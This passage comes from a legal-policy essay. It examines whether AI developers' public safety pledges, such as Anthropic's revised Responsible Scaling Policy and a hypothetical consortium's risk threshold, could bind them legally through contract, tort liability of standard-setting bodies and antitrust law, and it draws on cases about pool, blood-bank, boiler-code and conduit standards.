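A promise normally becomes an enforceable contract only if the other side gives something in return. Even a promise to the whole world can meet this condition. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), the Court of Appeal made an English firm pay Mrs Carlill the £100 it had advertised for anyone who used its remedy as directed and still caught influenza. Non-members do nothing comparable in return for a safety threshold. American courts can sometimes enforce a promise because someone reasonably relied on it, which might help a hospital that had dismissed its own testers because of the threshold. The hospital would have a weaker case if it knew that the developers could change the threshold at any time.

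Consumer protection law covers statements that mislead people. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers about something important to their choices, and has often done so when companies broke their own privacy policies. Duball notes that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Private citizens can also sue under some state laws. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court held that Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories could fall under the state's false advertising rules. The example consortium would risk liability if its staff already doubted that 50 was safe when they told the press it was. A developer that sincerely meant to keep a pledge, and later dropped it openly, has probably not deceived anyone.

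Securities law protects investors from false statements that affect the value of their shares. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy mine in West Virginia in 2010, stockholders sued over the company's earlier claims about its safety record, and a federal judge let the case proceed. As AI developers sell shares to the public, their safety claims will expose them to similar suits. But damages in such a case go to people who lost money on the stock, so anyone injured in an accident needs a different claim.

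A statute can turn a company's own policy into a legal duty. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a developer that fails to follow its own framework faces penalties. This makes pledges enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to pledge less. Not For Private Gain reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published a narrower framework for legal purposes alongside its older policy. Under the older policy, OpenAI works with outside testers, whereas under the new one it "may solicit and obtain input". The new framework also omits the older policy's provision for stopping development once a model reaches a critical level of ability.

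### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Charity law seemed to offer a way to enforce a public mission directly. Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years as a nonprofit, sued in 2024, alleging that its leaders had breached a charitable trust by building a business that enriched them. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), he wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone.

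On 18 May 2026 a nine-member jury unanimously rejected Musk's case against OpenAI after deliberating for less than two hours. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors found the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment were filed too late, so they did not consider the claim that Microsoft had helped with the breach. The jury found that Musk had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. He had three years to sue, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the case.

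So the court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, or whether its public statements had helped define that mission. Musk's lawyer stressed this in Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* and said he planned to appeal. Even a victory would have given only limited support for a duty to the public, because Musk sued over money he had given, not as a member of the "humanity" named in the Charter, and any money recovered would have gone to charity. A consortium that has received no charitable gifts would have nothing for a donor to reclaim.

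### Anthropic's withdrawn commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of what a company may change after making a pledge. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause developing and releasing its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of ability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It kept the company's existing safeguards and moved some stronger ones, such as security against theft by governments, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

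The company's main reason was competition. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) added that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments were acting slowly, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a single company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that rigid commitments are hard to get right so far in advance and can force a company to spend its effort on the wrong precautions. He would have designed a much less ambitious policy in 2023 had he expected people to treat it as unchangeable.

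Critics reply that Anthropic had encouraged people to treat it that way. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who had once insisted that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger answers that he was describing where the lines were and never said they could not move. A commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that people had based career decisions on the promise. Karnofsky thought this was probably partly true, but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen of who had promised what and who had relied on it.

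Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and the first version included an escape clause for extreme emergencies only, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the broader clause in the second version, Anthropic might relax its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards unless rivals fell short, but under the new policy it promises weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

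Anthropic's right to revise the policy surely covered new tests and better safeguards. The case that it also allowed the company to remove the central promise is much less convincing, because a commitment that the company can cancel at will gives almost no assurance. Competition is also a weak special justification, since Anthropic had foreseen the problem and written a clause for it. People who received personal assurances from employees have the strongest complaint, provided that the employees could speak for the company. The wider public's complaint is weaker because most people had never heard of the policy.

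On Scanlon's account, a promise binds only when it creates an expectation. This has the awkward consequence that Anthropic owed nothing to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that he had never given its policy the slightest credence. It also means that a company that kept breaking its promises would wrong fewer and fewer people, because fewer would believe it. Other philosophers, such as David Owens, avoid this result by holding that a promise gives the promisee authority over the promisor's conduct, whether or not the promisee expects it to be kept.

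Anthropic may still have been right to drop the policy. Habryka thinks the old version was unworkable and the company was right to abandon it, but that it should still answer for breaking a promise. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest change to a promise the company would not keep. They also value the regular risk reports Anthropic must now publish, although the company still judges its own work in most cases.

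Anthropic gave very little formal notice. Version 3.0 requires it only to publish a change on or before the day it takes effect, and Anthropic's list of versions shows three more revisions by 26 May. But it acted before its models reached the capability levels at which the strictest safeguards would have applied, so legislators who had relied on the promise still had some time to respond. An engineer who had joined the company because of the promise could not undo the years already spent there. Under Scanlon's weaker duties, a developer could strengthen a safeguard immediately, but would normally have to announce that it was relaxing one early enough for people to protect themselves.

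### Does a joint pledge bind more tightly?

If competition makes individual pledges fragile, a joint pledge should hold better. Anthropic has moved some way towards one. It now promises that if all its leading competitors can make a strong case that their models are safe, it will match their overall efforts to reduce risk and will delay its own models until it can. If three developers each made such a promise and could check one another's safeguards, none could easily justify withdrawing by citing reckless rivals.

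The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues that people who commit themselves jointly cannot withdraw without the others' agreement, and that the others are entitled to complain if one of them simply leaves. In the example consortium, if one company abandoned the threshold, the other two would be entitled to object and well informed enough to do so. But a joint pledge has a weakness that a single company's pledge lacks. If each promise depends on the others, one company's breach may release the other two.

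A joint pledge gives much less protection when all the members are tempted to break it at the same time. If all three developers have a launch due in the autumn and a model that scores 55, they can vote to release one another, and non-members have grounds for complaint only if the promise was also made to them. American courts sometimes let outsiders enforce a contract if the parties meant it to benefit them, but the developers could rule this out with a single sentence in the agreement. The promise would be harder to escape if the developers also made it to a government and needed that government's consent to change it. However, a government eager for its own companies to win the AI race might consent easily.

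## Have courts held standard-setting associations liable to outsiders?

Some Americans injured by products or treatments that met an industry safety standard have sued the association that set it, and a few have won. They had no contract with the association and sued for negligence, which requires a duty of care, a careless breach of it, and resulting harm. These claims did not depend on a promise or a fiduciary relationship, so a bystander to whom the example consortium never promised anything might have one too.

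Courts disagree about when an association owes outsiders a duty of care, and two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same decision by the same association. A judge decides whether a duty exists. If the judge finds none, the case normally ends without a trial, so no jury considers the quality of the standard.

### Section 324A

American law does not generally require anyone to rescue a stranger, but a person who starts to help must do so carefully. Section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts extends this rule to people who provide a service to one person that protects another. The Restatement is an influential summary of judge-made law, not a statute, so the section has force only where a state's courts have accepted it. In the California Supreme Court's *Artiglio v. Corning Inc* (1998), the judges divided it into roughly these elements:

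- Someone undertakes to provide a service to another person, with or without payment.
- He should recognise that third persons need the service for their protection.
- He performs it without reasonable care.
- A third person suffers physical harm as a result.
- In addition, his carelessness increased the risk of harm, or he had taken over a duty that the other person owed to the third person, or the harm came about because someone relied on him.

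Heidt (2010), in *Damned for Their Judgment*, illustrates the section with a Louisiana case in which a cat had bitten a woman and a volunteer promised her husband to keep it confined until they could tell whether it had rabies. The volunteer carelessly let the cat escape, and the woman recovered damages for the painful treatment she had to undergo as a result.

In the example consortium, the service would be choosing a safety threshold for the members, and non-members would be the third persons. The threshold would increase the risk if it led a developer that used to stop at 30 to release models that scored 45. The consortium would take over a member's duty if that member closed its own safety team and left the decision to the consortium. A member or a hospital might also rely on the threshold. The person harmed need not be the one who relied on it, so a bystander who has never heard of the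 threshold could still have a claim, which makes the section more useful to her than Scanlon's account of promises.

The section covers only physical harm to people or their property, so a translator who loses work to a new model could not rely on it. It also covers only the task that someone took on. In *Artiglio*, women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical over research into silicone's toxicity. Dow Chemical had done much of this research for Dow Corning, a company it half owned, years before Dow Corning sold any implants. The court accepted that Dow Chemical had undertaken the research but held that it could not have foreseen harm to these patients. The judges added that a volunteer need not keep helping forever, citing a bartender who had twice arranged a drunken customer's ride home and did not have to do it again. On this reasoning, a consortium that tests whether models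 can help with biological weapons has not undertaken to protect anyone from cyberattacks.

### Standards that nobody has to follow

Associations usually argue that they only give advice. *Beasock v. Dioguardi Enterprises, Inc* (1985) concerned a man who died while inflating a tyre that somebody had mounted on a rim of the wrong size. His widow sued the Tire and Rim Association, which published guidelines on which tyres fit which rims. The New York Supreme Court (a trial court, despite its name) found that the association owed no duty because it had no authority over the manufacturers. A year later, in *Howard v. Poseidon Pools*, another New York judge applied the same test to a claim against the National Spa and Pool Institute, a trade association that published safety standards for swimming pools. The plaintiff had injured himself diving into an above-ground pool. The judge thought it unreasonable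 to hold one party liable for another's negligence if it could not have prevented that negligence.

The institute won again in *Meyers v. Donnatacci* (1987), decided by the Superior Court of New Jersey. Richard Meyers, a guest at a barbecue, had dived into the shallow end of a pool and lost the use of his arms and legs. He complained that the institute had known for years about spinal injuries from shallow dives and had done nothing to prevent them, not that its standards were wrong. The judge replied that a builder could ignore the standards and remain a member, and that the most the institute could do to a member was expel it.

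The judge also rejected each of the three alternatives in section 324A. The institute had not increased the risk, because shallow water was dangerous whatever it did. It had given its members a forum without taking over their duties to customers. The members could not sensibly claim to have relied on the standards, because they knew the standards were only their fellow members' consensus. This argument about reliance would work quite well against a developer in the example consortium, which knows exactly how it and its rivals arrived at 50, but less well against a hospital that took no part in the discussions.

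Three years later, in *King v. National Spa and Pool Institute* (1990), the Supreme Court of Alabama took the opposite view. Kenneth Halpern had bought a house in Mobile with a pool that met the institute's standards, including those for its diving board. He dived from the board, broke his neck and died some months later. His estate argued that the pool was too small for the board and that the standard should not have allowed the combination.

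The Alabama judges agreed that the institute had been free not to write standards, but held that once it wrote them, it had to take care. They relied heavily on the standards' own wording. The foreword promised to keep studying "the needs of the consumer", and an appendix named safety as a basic consideration. The judges asked whose safety this could mean, if not that of people like Halpern. Halpern had never heard of the standards, but the builder's reliance on them could be enough. Nor did it matter in principle that the standards were voluntary or that the institute did not control its members. The judges sent the case back for further proceedings and did not decide whether the institute had been careless.

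The Alabama judges said they might have decided *Meyers* the same way on its facts, because it concerned a failure to warn and not a bad standard. But they rejected the New Jersey judge's reasoning about control, and I think they were right in an industry where everyone follows the standard anyway. Heidt opposes liability for standard-setters, but he concedes that a standard influences the product and that courts in other settings have found influence alone to be enough. In one California case, a radio station owed a duty to other motorists after its disc jockey encouraged listeners to race to a location.

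### What the association knew

In 1991, 16-year-old Shawn Meneely dived from a jump board into a pool owned by a friend's grandfather. He hit the slope between the deep and shallow ends, broke his neck and was paralyzed from the neck down. The institute's standard allowed this board on this type of pool, and a label on the board cited the standard.

According to the Washington Court of Appeals in *Meneely v. S.R. Smith, Inc.* (2000), the institute had known about the danger since the early 1970s. A research firm it hired reported in June 1974 that water alone would not reliably slow a diver to a safe speed in a pool of any practical depth. An institute subcommittee noted that very few divers got hurt and inferred that they must be steering upwards with their hands and arms. So the institute kept its standard and published a brochure about steering up. In 1982 a consulting engineer recommended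 banning jump boards from these pools, and the institute again made no change.

The jury blamed the institute for 60 per cent of Meneely's $11 million in damages, and the appeal judges upheld the verdict. They relied on Washington's own doctrine of voluntary rescue, which resembles section 324A, and left open whether to adopt that section. The institute had no formal power over its members, but it published the industry's only comprehensive safety standards, and several building codes had adopted some or all of them. A manufacturer that declared its board unsuitable for these pools would have lost business to competitors. The judges concluded that members followed the standard "out of economic imperative". AI developers racing to release models would be under much the same pressure.

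The judge in *Meyers* had read the same 1974 report and found it too technical and inconclusive to make Meyers's injury foreseeable. The facts partly explain the difference, since the report was about diving boards and Meyers had dived into the shallow end. But the difference also suggests that much can depend on how one judge reads a technical document. A report finding that an AI model gave a few novices some help with a dangerous experiment could easily divide judges in the same way.

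An association may prefer not to do research if what it learns could make it liable. Negligence law reduces this incentive by also considering what the association should have known. A consortium that refused to look at evidence everyone else in the field was discussing could still be held liable.

### Infected blood and unsettled science

The American Association of Blood Banks set standards for most of the country's blood banks when AIDS appeared in the early 1980s. No direct test for HIV was available until 1985, but blood banks could have used a "surrogate" test for signs of hepatitis B, which was common among the people most at risk of AIDS. A federal task force recommended surrogate testing in January 1983. The association objected that it would cost too much and lead blood banks to reject too much healthy blood.

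In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a $405,000 award against the association for negligently failing to recommend a blood-screening test. William Snyder had contracted HIV from a transfusion during heart surgery in August 1984, and a jury found the association 30 per cent responsible for his $1.35 million in damages. The association also inspected and accredited its members every year, and New Jersey accepted its inspections in place of the state's own. The director of the blood centre that supplied Snyder's blood called the association's standards "basically the Bible" and testified that the centre would have used the test had the association recommended it.

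The court also considered a press release assuring people that "every precaution is being taken" and an internal report from early 1983 advising that the most the association could do was "buy time". The judges saw the press release as an invitation to rely on the association. The example consortium's statement that its threshold keeps the public safe would probably count against it in the same way.

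The California Court of Appeal's *N.N.V. v. American Assn. of Blood Banks* (1999) concerned a baby who contracted HIV during heart surgery in December 1984. His lawyers made the same complaint about surrogate testing, but the court held that the association had owed him no duty to adopt particular standards. It criticised the New Jersey judges for asking whether AIDS could foreseeably spread through blood rather than whether this particular test would foreseeably have reduced the danger.

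The evidence on that question was mixed. One expert estimated that the test could have prevented about 21 per cent of cases. But some people feared that those at risk would give blood just to get tested, and two studies had found the test a poor indicator of AIDS. No federal agency had recommended it by the time of the operation, and there was no evidence that it would have excluded the donor whose blood infected the baby. The court concluded that a professional medical association should not be liable for choosing between scientific opinions when experts have reached no consensus and nobody has shown fraud or bad faith.

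The California court asked the better question, because knowing about a danger does not establish that a proposed precaution works. But it is less clear why doubt about a precaution should remove the duty, when it could instead be a reason to find that the association had been careful enough. Judge Amos, dissenting in part, took roughly this approach. He agreed that the association had not breached the standard of care, but thought that it owed patients a duty because its mission statement promised high standards of care for them. On his view, an association can win when the science is divided, but it must still consider patients.

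*N.N.V.* did not settle the matter nationally. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2000), courts in New York and Louisiana had followed *Snyder*. But Heidt cites a federal court in Louisiana that refused in 1999 to hold the National Fire Protection Association liable for its standards, fearing overwhelming liability to people with whom the association had no relationship. The third Restatement largely keeps the rule in section 324A but lets judges refuse to find a duty on grounds of principle or policy, even when the facts fit the rule.

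### Certifiers, and the position in Europe

American courts have more readily held organizations liable for certifying a particular product or manufacturer than for setting a standard for a whole class of products. In *FNS Mortgage Service Corp. v. Pacific General Group* (1994), a plumbing association had kept a manufacturer's plastic pipes on its approved list after finding them defective. Building inspectors relied on the list, and the court held that the association owed a duty to the people who ended up with the pipes. In *N.N.V.*, the California Court of Appeal distinguished the case because any mistake by the blood association lay in choosing a standard, not in inspecting anyone.

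European courts have had far fewer occasions to decide whether a standard-setter is liable to outsiders. The Dutch legal scholar Paul Verbruggen, who has compared the American and European positions, argues in *Good Governance of Private Standardization and the Role of Tort Law* (2019) that tort law can encourage private standard-setters to follow better procedures. In *Watson v British Boxing Board of Control* (2000), an English case close to *Snyder*, the Court of Appeal held the board liable to a boxer who suffered brain damage after a fight, because its rules had not required proper resuscitation equipment at the ringside. But Watson held a licence from the board and had to box under its rules, so he was less of an outsider than a bystander to an AI release would be.

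The best-known European case about a certifier is *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). A French company had secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, had approved the manufacturer's quality system, as EU law required before the implants could go on sale. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000.

The EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all necessary steps to fulfil its obligations. The court accepted that certification was meant to protect patients but left it to each country's law to decide whether they could claim damages. Schmitt lost in Germany, where the courts found that TÜV had received no such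 evidence. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in a case that other women had brought, although the certificate and the EU rules behind it were the same.

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might accredit auditors, which would put it one step further from the public than TÜV was. Someone harmed by a model would have to show that the auditor had been careless and that the authority had been careless in accrediting it. If the authority tested models itself and approved them for release, its position would be much more like the plumbing association's.

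### The threshold as advice and as a rule

Suppose someone uses a model that scored 45 to make a dangerous pathogen, and the family of a bystander who dies sues the example consortium. The consortium's risk of liability would depend heavily on how the threshold worked.

In an advisory version, the three developers publish 50 as a recommended limit, nobody checks the scores, and any of them may release a model that scores 55. A judge who followed *Beasock* or *Meyers* would probably dismiss the family's claim, while one who followed *King* might let it proceed, particularly if public safety was the published standard's stated aim. The family would still have to show that the recommendation affected the outcome. If the developer would have released the model anyway, the threshold neither increased the risk nor induced anyone to rely on it.

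In an enforced version, the members inspect one another's tests and can block a release, and a government accepts their results in place of its own testing. This consortium looks much more like the blood association in New Jersey. It could have stopped the model by choosing 30, so it could hardly argue it had no control. The enforced version is presumably safer for the public but more likely to lead to liability, so developers who wanted to avoid lawsuits would have some reason to prefer the weaker arrangement.

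The members' knowledge could matter even more than their power. If experts honestly disagreed about whether 30 or 50 was the right threshold, the consortium could rely on *N.N.V.* But if its own study had found that models scoring in the forties gave novices real help, and it had neither lowered the threshold nor warned anyone, its position would be closer to the pool institute's in *Meneely*.

The consortium might also argue that it had met the standard of care in its field. The baby's lawyers in *N.N.V.* countered this defence by arguing that a profession's collective opinion deserves less deference when the profession consists of three organisations at most. The court disagreed, because each blood organisation represented many members and the relevant community also included federal agencies. Neither reason would help three AI companies much if they were the only ones who had studied the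 question. They would do better if a government laboratory had looked at the same evidence and independently accepted 50.

Another difficulty for the family is that none of the association cases involved a criminal who deliberately misused a product, and courts are often reluctant to blame one party for another's crime. The developers could hardly call this crime unforeseeable, though, since their test exists to measure how much a model would help someone commit it. The family would probably find it harder to prove that the attacker could not have succeeded with another model or a textbook than to prove foreseeability.

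Government involvement could make a standard-setting association harder to sue. In *Snyder*, Justice Garibaldi, the only justice to side with the blood association, agreed that it owed patients a duty but would have held it liable only for bad faith, because public officials who made the same decision would have been immune. The majority refused to limit the association's liability in this way because no government had given it its task or supervised it. They contrasted the association with the National Association of Securities Dealers, which another court had held immune from claims over how it disciplined its members because it acted under a mandate from Congress. That body later became part of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the model for Hassabis's proposal. A similar body for AI might therefore give the public a federal overseer but take away some people's right to sue.

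### Careless or disloyal?

All of these rulings concern the duty of care. *Snyder* is the clearest example. The New Jersey court found that the blood association had been consistently committed to itself and its members, and that no law required it to "subordinate its interests to those of the public". A court that thought the association owed patients loyalty would have treated this as a breach. Instead, the court used it to explain why the association did not deserve a public agency's immunity, and held the association liable because it had been unreasonable about the evidence.

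As early as 1971, an official of the pool institute told a convention that lawyers had begun to ask whether the institute wrote its standards so that its members could build a particular pool or out of concern for the people who would swim in it. Meneely did not have to prove where the institute's loyalty lay. He won because the institute kept a standard that it should have known was dangerous, and he would have won even if every committee member had sincerely believed in steering up.

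Conversely, a negligence claim would probably fail if the three developers chose 50 to protect their launches but the evidence also supported that number. Motive could still matter to the defence, because *N.N.V.* protects associations that act in good faith, and both Garibaldi and Heidt would make bad faith the test of liability. Under such a rule, the family's lawyers would ask for the developers' launch schedules and internal messages, much as they would in a disloyalty case. If the lawyers proved that the members had chosen 50 for the sake of their launches, the members might lose their protection, but they would not gain a duty to put the public first. The family would presumably still need to show physical harm and a causal link to the threshold, whereas a beneficiary can recover a disloyal trustee's profits without showing either.

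### Would liability stop people from writing standards?

Heidt argues that negligence claims against standard-setters do more harm than good. Deeper pools make divers less likely to hit the bottom but weak swimmers more likely to drown. A jury with a paralysed diver in front of it does not see the swimmers whom a shallower pool saved, and a later jury could condemn the institute for making its pools too deep. An AI threshold involves a similar trade-off, since a stricter one could prevent deaths in an epidemic but delay a model that would help patients.

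He also points out that the institute's members were volunteers who earned nothing directly from writing standards, while the information in a good standard benefits everyone. An organisation that is liable for its mistakes but receives little of the benefit may decide not to write standards at all. The court in *N.N.V.* added that liability might discourage revision, because a new standard could look like an admission that the old one was wrong. American rules of evidence reduce this risk because they generally prevent a claimant from using a later safety measure to prove earlier negligence.

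The pool institute's history gives these arguments some support. It was in and out of bankruptcy in 2000, and by autumn 2002 it faced more than $50 million in tort damages. Heidt notes that the liability policies associations usually buy do not cover bodily injury. But the institute came out of bankruptcy in 2004 under a new name, the Association of Pool and Spa Professionals, and a separate foundation took over developing standards. The lawsuits nearly destroyed the organisation, but the industry continued to set standards. This one case cannot show how many other associations quietly abandoned a project or chose vaguer wording.

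The judges in *Meneely* thought the danger was smaller than the trade associations feared, because the institute had ignored research it had commissioned. An association can avoid that kind of liability by acting on what it learns. The argument about unpaid volunteers is also weaker for frontier developers, which have far more money than a pool association. They also sell the products that their threshold would allow, so they gain much of the benefit if the threshold is set too high.

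The consortium's members are also the manufacturers. Heidt would still let an injured swimmer sue the company that built the pool, and a bystander could likewise try to sue the developer that released the model. A claim against the consortium would matter most if that developer had gone bankrupt, or if the harmful model came from a smaller firm that had adopted the threshold without helping to write it.

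The developers could protect themselves by having a small non-profit with few assets set the threshold. An injured person might then win in court but collect almost nothing. Heidt wrote in 2010 that he knew of no successful claimant who had tried to collect from an association's members, but he thought agency law would strongly support such an attempt. If the consortium were not a separate legal entity, the family would have to sue the three companies from the start.

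## Does competition law help or hinder a duty to the public?

Like injured people, firms that lose sales because of a safety standard sue the body that wrote it. They do so under competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, and have won important cases against standard-setters and their members, for reasons that sometimes resemble a duty of loyalty. But antitrust law could stop the three developers in the example consortium from doing what a duty to the public might require, such as delaying their models together.

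### Why rivals who write standards face antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, but courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains the two ways courts decide what is unreasonable. Some agreements between competitors, such as those that fix prices or simply limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without examining their effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

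A product safety standard nearly always restrains trade a little, because firms that adopt it agree not to sell certain products. Courts usually tolerate this because buyers benefit from knowing that a boiler is unlikely to explode. But many of the people who know enough to write a standard are employed by companies that sell the product, and they may be tempted to write it so that a rival's version fails. Sagers (2011), in *Standardization and Markets*, argues that government does not oversee most matters governed by standards, and that price competition does not control the standards either. If that is right, antitrust law is one of the few outside checks on standards.

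### The boiler code

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a safety code for boilers, which 46 states had adopted by the time the U.S. Supreme Court decided *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982). The code required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Its newer rival, Hydrolevel, sold one with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

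John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, worded to get a negative answer. ASME's staff routinely passed such letters to the chairman, so Hardin answered the letter he had helped draft. In the reply, which went out on ASME's stationery, he warned that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay. But a cutoff fitted high enough on the boiler can have a short delay and still act in time. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's device did not meet the code.

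When Hydrolevel complained, ASME conceded that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it added a warning that James had suggested. After the Wall Street Journal reported the affair, ASME investigated but did not discover James's part in the letter, and it concluded that its officials had acted properly. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

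ASME argued that it should not be liable for volunteers who had acted for another company's benefit and without its approval. The Supreme Court held it liable, six to three. The majority reasoned that Hardin's letter had hurt Hydrolevel because ASME's reputation gave the letter weight, and that only ASME could take systematic steps to prevent such abuses. If ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have a reason not to look for abuses. A successful private claimant in an antitrust case recovers three times its loss, which raised the stakes for ASME.

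### The vote on plastic conduit

Hardin and James had hidden what they were doing, but the defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) had complied with the letter of the National Fire Protection Association's rules. The association publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments copy into law. The code allowed steel conduit (tubing that carries electrical wires through a building), and in 1980 a manufacturer of plastic conduit asked the association to approve its product as well. An expert panel approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority at the annual meeting.

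Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, joined other steel interests in recruiting 230 new members to vote against the plastic. The companies spent more than $100,000 on membership fees and travel. Allied itself brought in 155 of the recruits, including the wife of a sales director. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to direct the voting. None of the recruits spoke, and few had the technical documents they needed to follow the discussion. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390, according to the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court oral argument. It would have passed easily without the recruits.

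A jury awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million before trebling, as Judge Lumbard noted on appeal. Allied argued that antitrust law does not apply to lobbying a government, and that influencing a code which governments routinely copy amounts to the same thing. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument seven to two because the association was a private body, rather than a legislature, and its members included competitors with money at stake. Complying with the association's rules did not help Allied either, because a standard can be expected to help competition only if there are safeguards against bias from members with a financial interest.

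The fear that plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes in a fire had a scientific basis. The steel makers might have been right to oppose the conduit, but they won the vote without arguing the point.

### Something like loyalty, for the benefit of rivals

These rulings come close to the fiduciary rule against conflicts of interest. James used a trusted position in a safety body to help his employer, the kind of conduct a duty of loyalty forbids. Before the Supreme Court ruled in *Hydrolevel*, Howe and Badger (1982) argued in *Antitrust Challenge to Non-Profit Certification Organizations* that certification bodies have a "distinct duty" to guard against such conflicts. They wanted courts to treat good safeguards as evidence that the body itself had not conspired with a rogue volunteer. The Supreme Court's rule is stricter, because a body can be liable for what its volunteers do in its name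 even if it had safeguards.

Competition law does not require anyone to be loyal to the public. The "disloyal agent" in Justice Powell's *Hydrolevel* dissent was disloyal to ASME. Private claimants under the antitrust statutes must have suffered a loss to their business or property. Hydrolevel met that requirement because it had lost sales, but a tenant injured by an exploding boiler could not have sued under the same statutes, even if the code had been far too lenient.

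If two members of the example consortium lowered the threshold to 30 purely to shut out the third, the excluded company could have a strong antitrust claim, and it would have the money and inside knowledge to pursue it. If all three voted for a threshold of 50 to protect their launches, nobody would lose a sale, and customers would get new models sooner. Antitrust law would give hardly anyone grounds to object, although this is the vote that puts the public at risk. Antitrust law therefore does much more to prevent self-dealing when a standard is too strict than when it is too lax.

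However, competition law can apply if the developers also promise one another not to be more careful than the threshold requires, because they would then be agreeing not to compete on safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. A consortium can avoid this problem by making its threshold a minimum and leaving each member free to be more careful, for example by stopping at 30.

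### Public safety as a defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended a rule in its code of ethics that stopped members from bidding against one another on price. It argued that price competition would lead engineers to do cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. It reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, so a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful in its industry.

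Developers who want to slow down together make a very similar argument, that competition pushes each of them to release models before the safety work is done. One of the antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) answered that the engineers' case arguably prevents courts and agencies from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition at all. The same expert worried that if safety could justify a restraint, other social and economic aims would soon be used to justify restraints too.

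Safety is sometimes relevant, however. A standard that makes a product more reliable can help competition, because buyers can trust what they are getting and newcomers can show that their products are good enough. In *Hydrolevel*, the Court also left open how it would treat a good-faith interpretation of a code "reasonably supported by health or safety considerations", noting that the case did not involve one.

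This reasoning works better for customers than for bystanders. A hospital buying a model wants one without hidden faults, so the model's safety is part of its quality as a product. If the threshold saves a bystander from an engineered epidemic, her survival is harder to describe as a benefit to competition, because she has bought nothing. A standard that mainly protects bystanders may therefore be harder to defend than one that mainly protects customers, which is awkward for anyone who thinks a consortium should put non-members first.

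### Slowing down together and sharing what they know

Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to limit output. If the court found that the agreement had no other purpose, it would be illegal per se, and a safety justification would be unlikely to save it. The firm thinks competitors who jointly fund safety research while each sets its own timetable are in a much better position than competitors who agree to develop their models more slowly.

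Exchanging test methods is different again, because every developer remains free to release whatever it likes. That is true whether one developer shows its rivals a better way to test if a model can help make a biological weapon or warns them about a new kind of attack. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating an agreement to stress-test each other's commercial models, which would also leave each company in charge of its own releases.

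The federal antitrust agencies dealt with a similar problem in 2014, when companies feared that warning one another about hackers might be illegal. A legal analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, describes the agencies' joint policy statement as a useful model for AI. The agencies explained that properly designed sharing of technical information, such as the signs of an attack and the defences against it, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, unlike sharing prices, output, costs or strategic plans. AI developers could use the same approach to share weaknesses in their models and reports of incidents. But the statement offers little help with release dates or the pace of development, because it does not cover business decisions of that kind.

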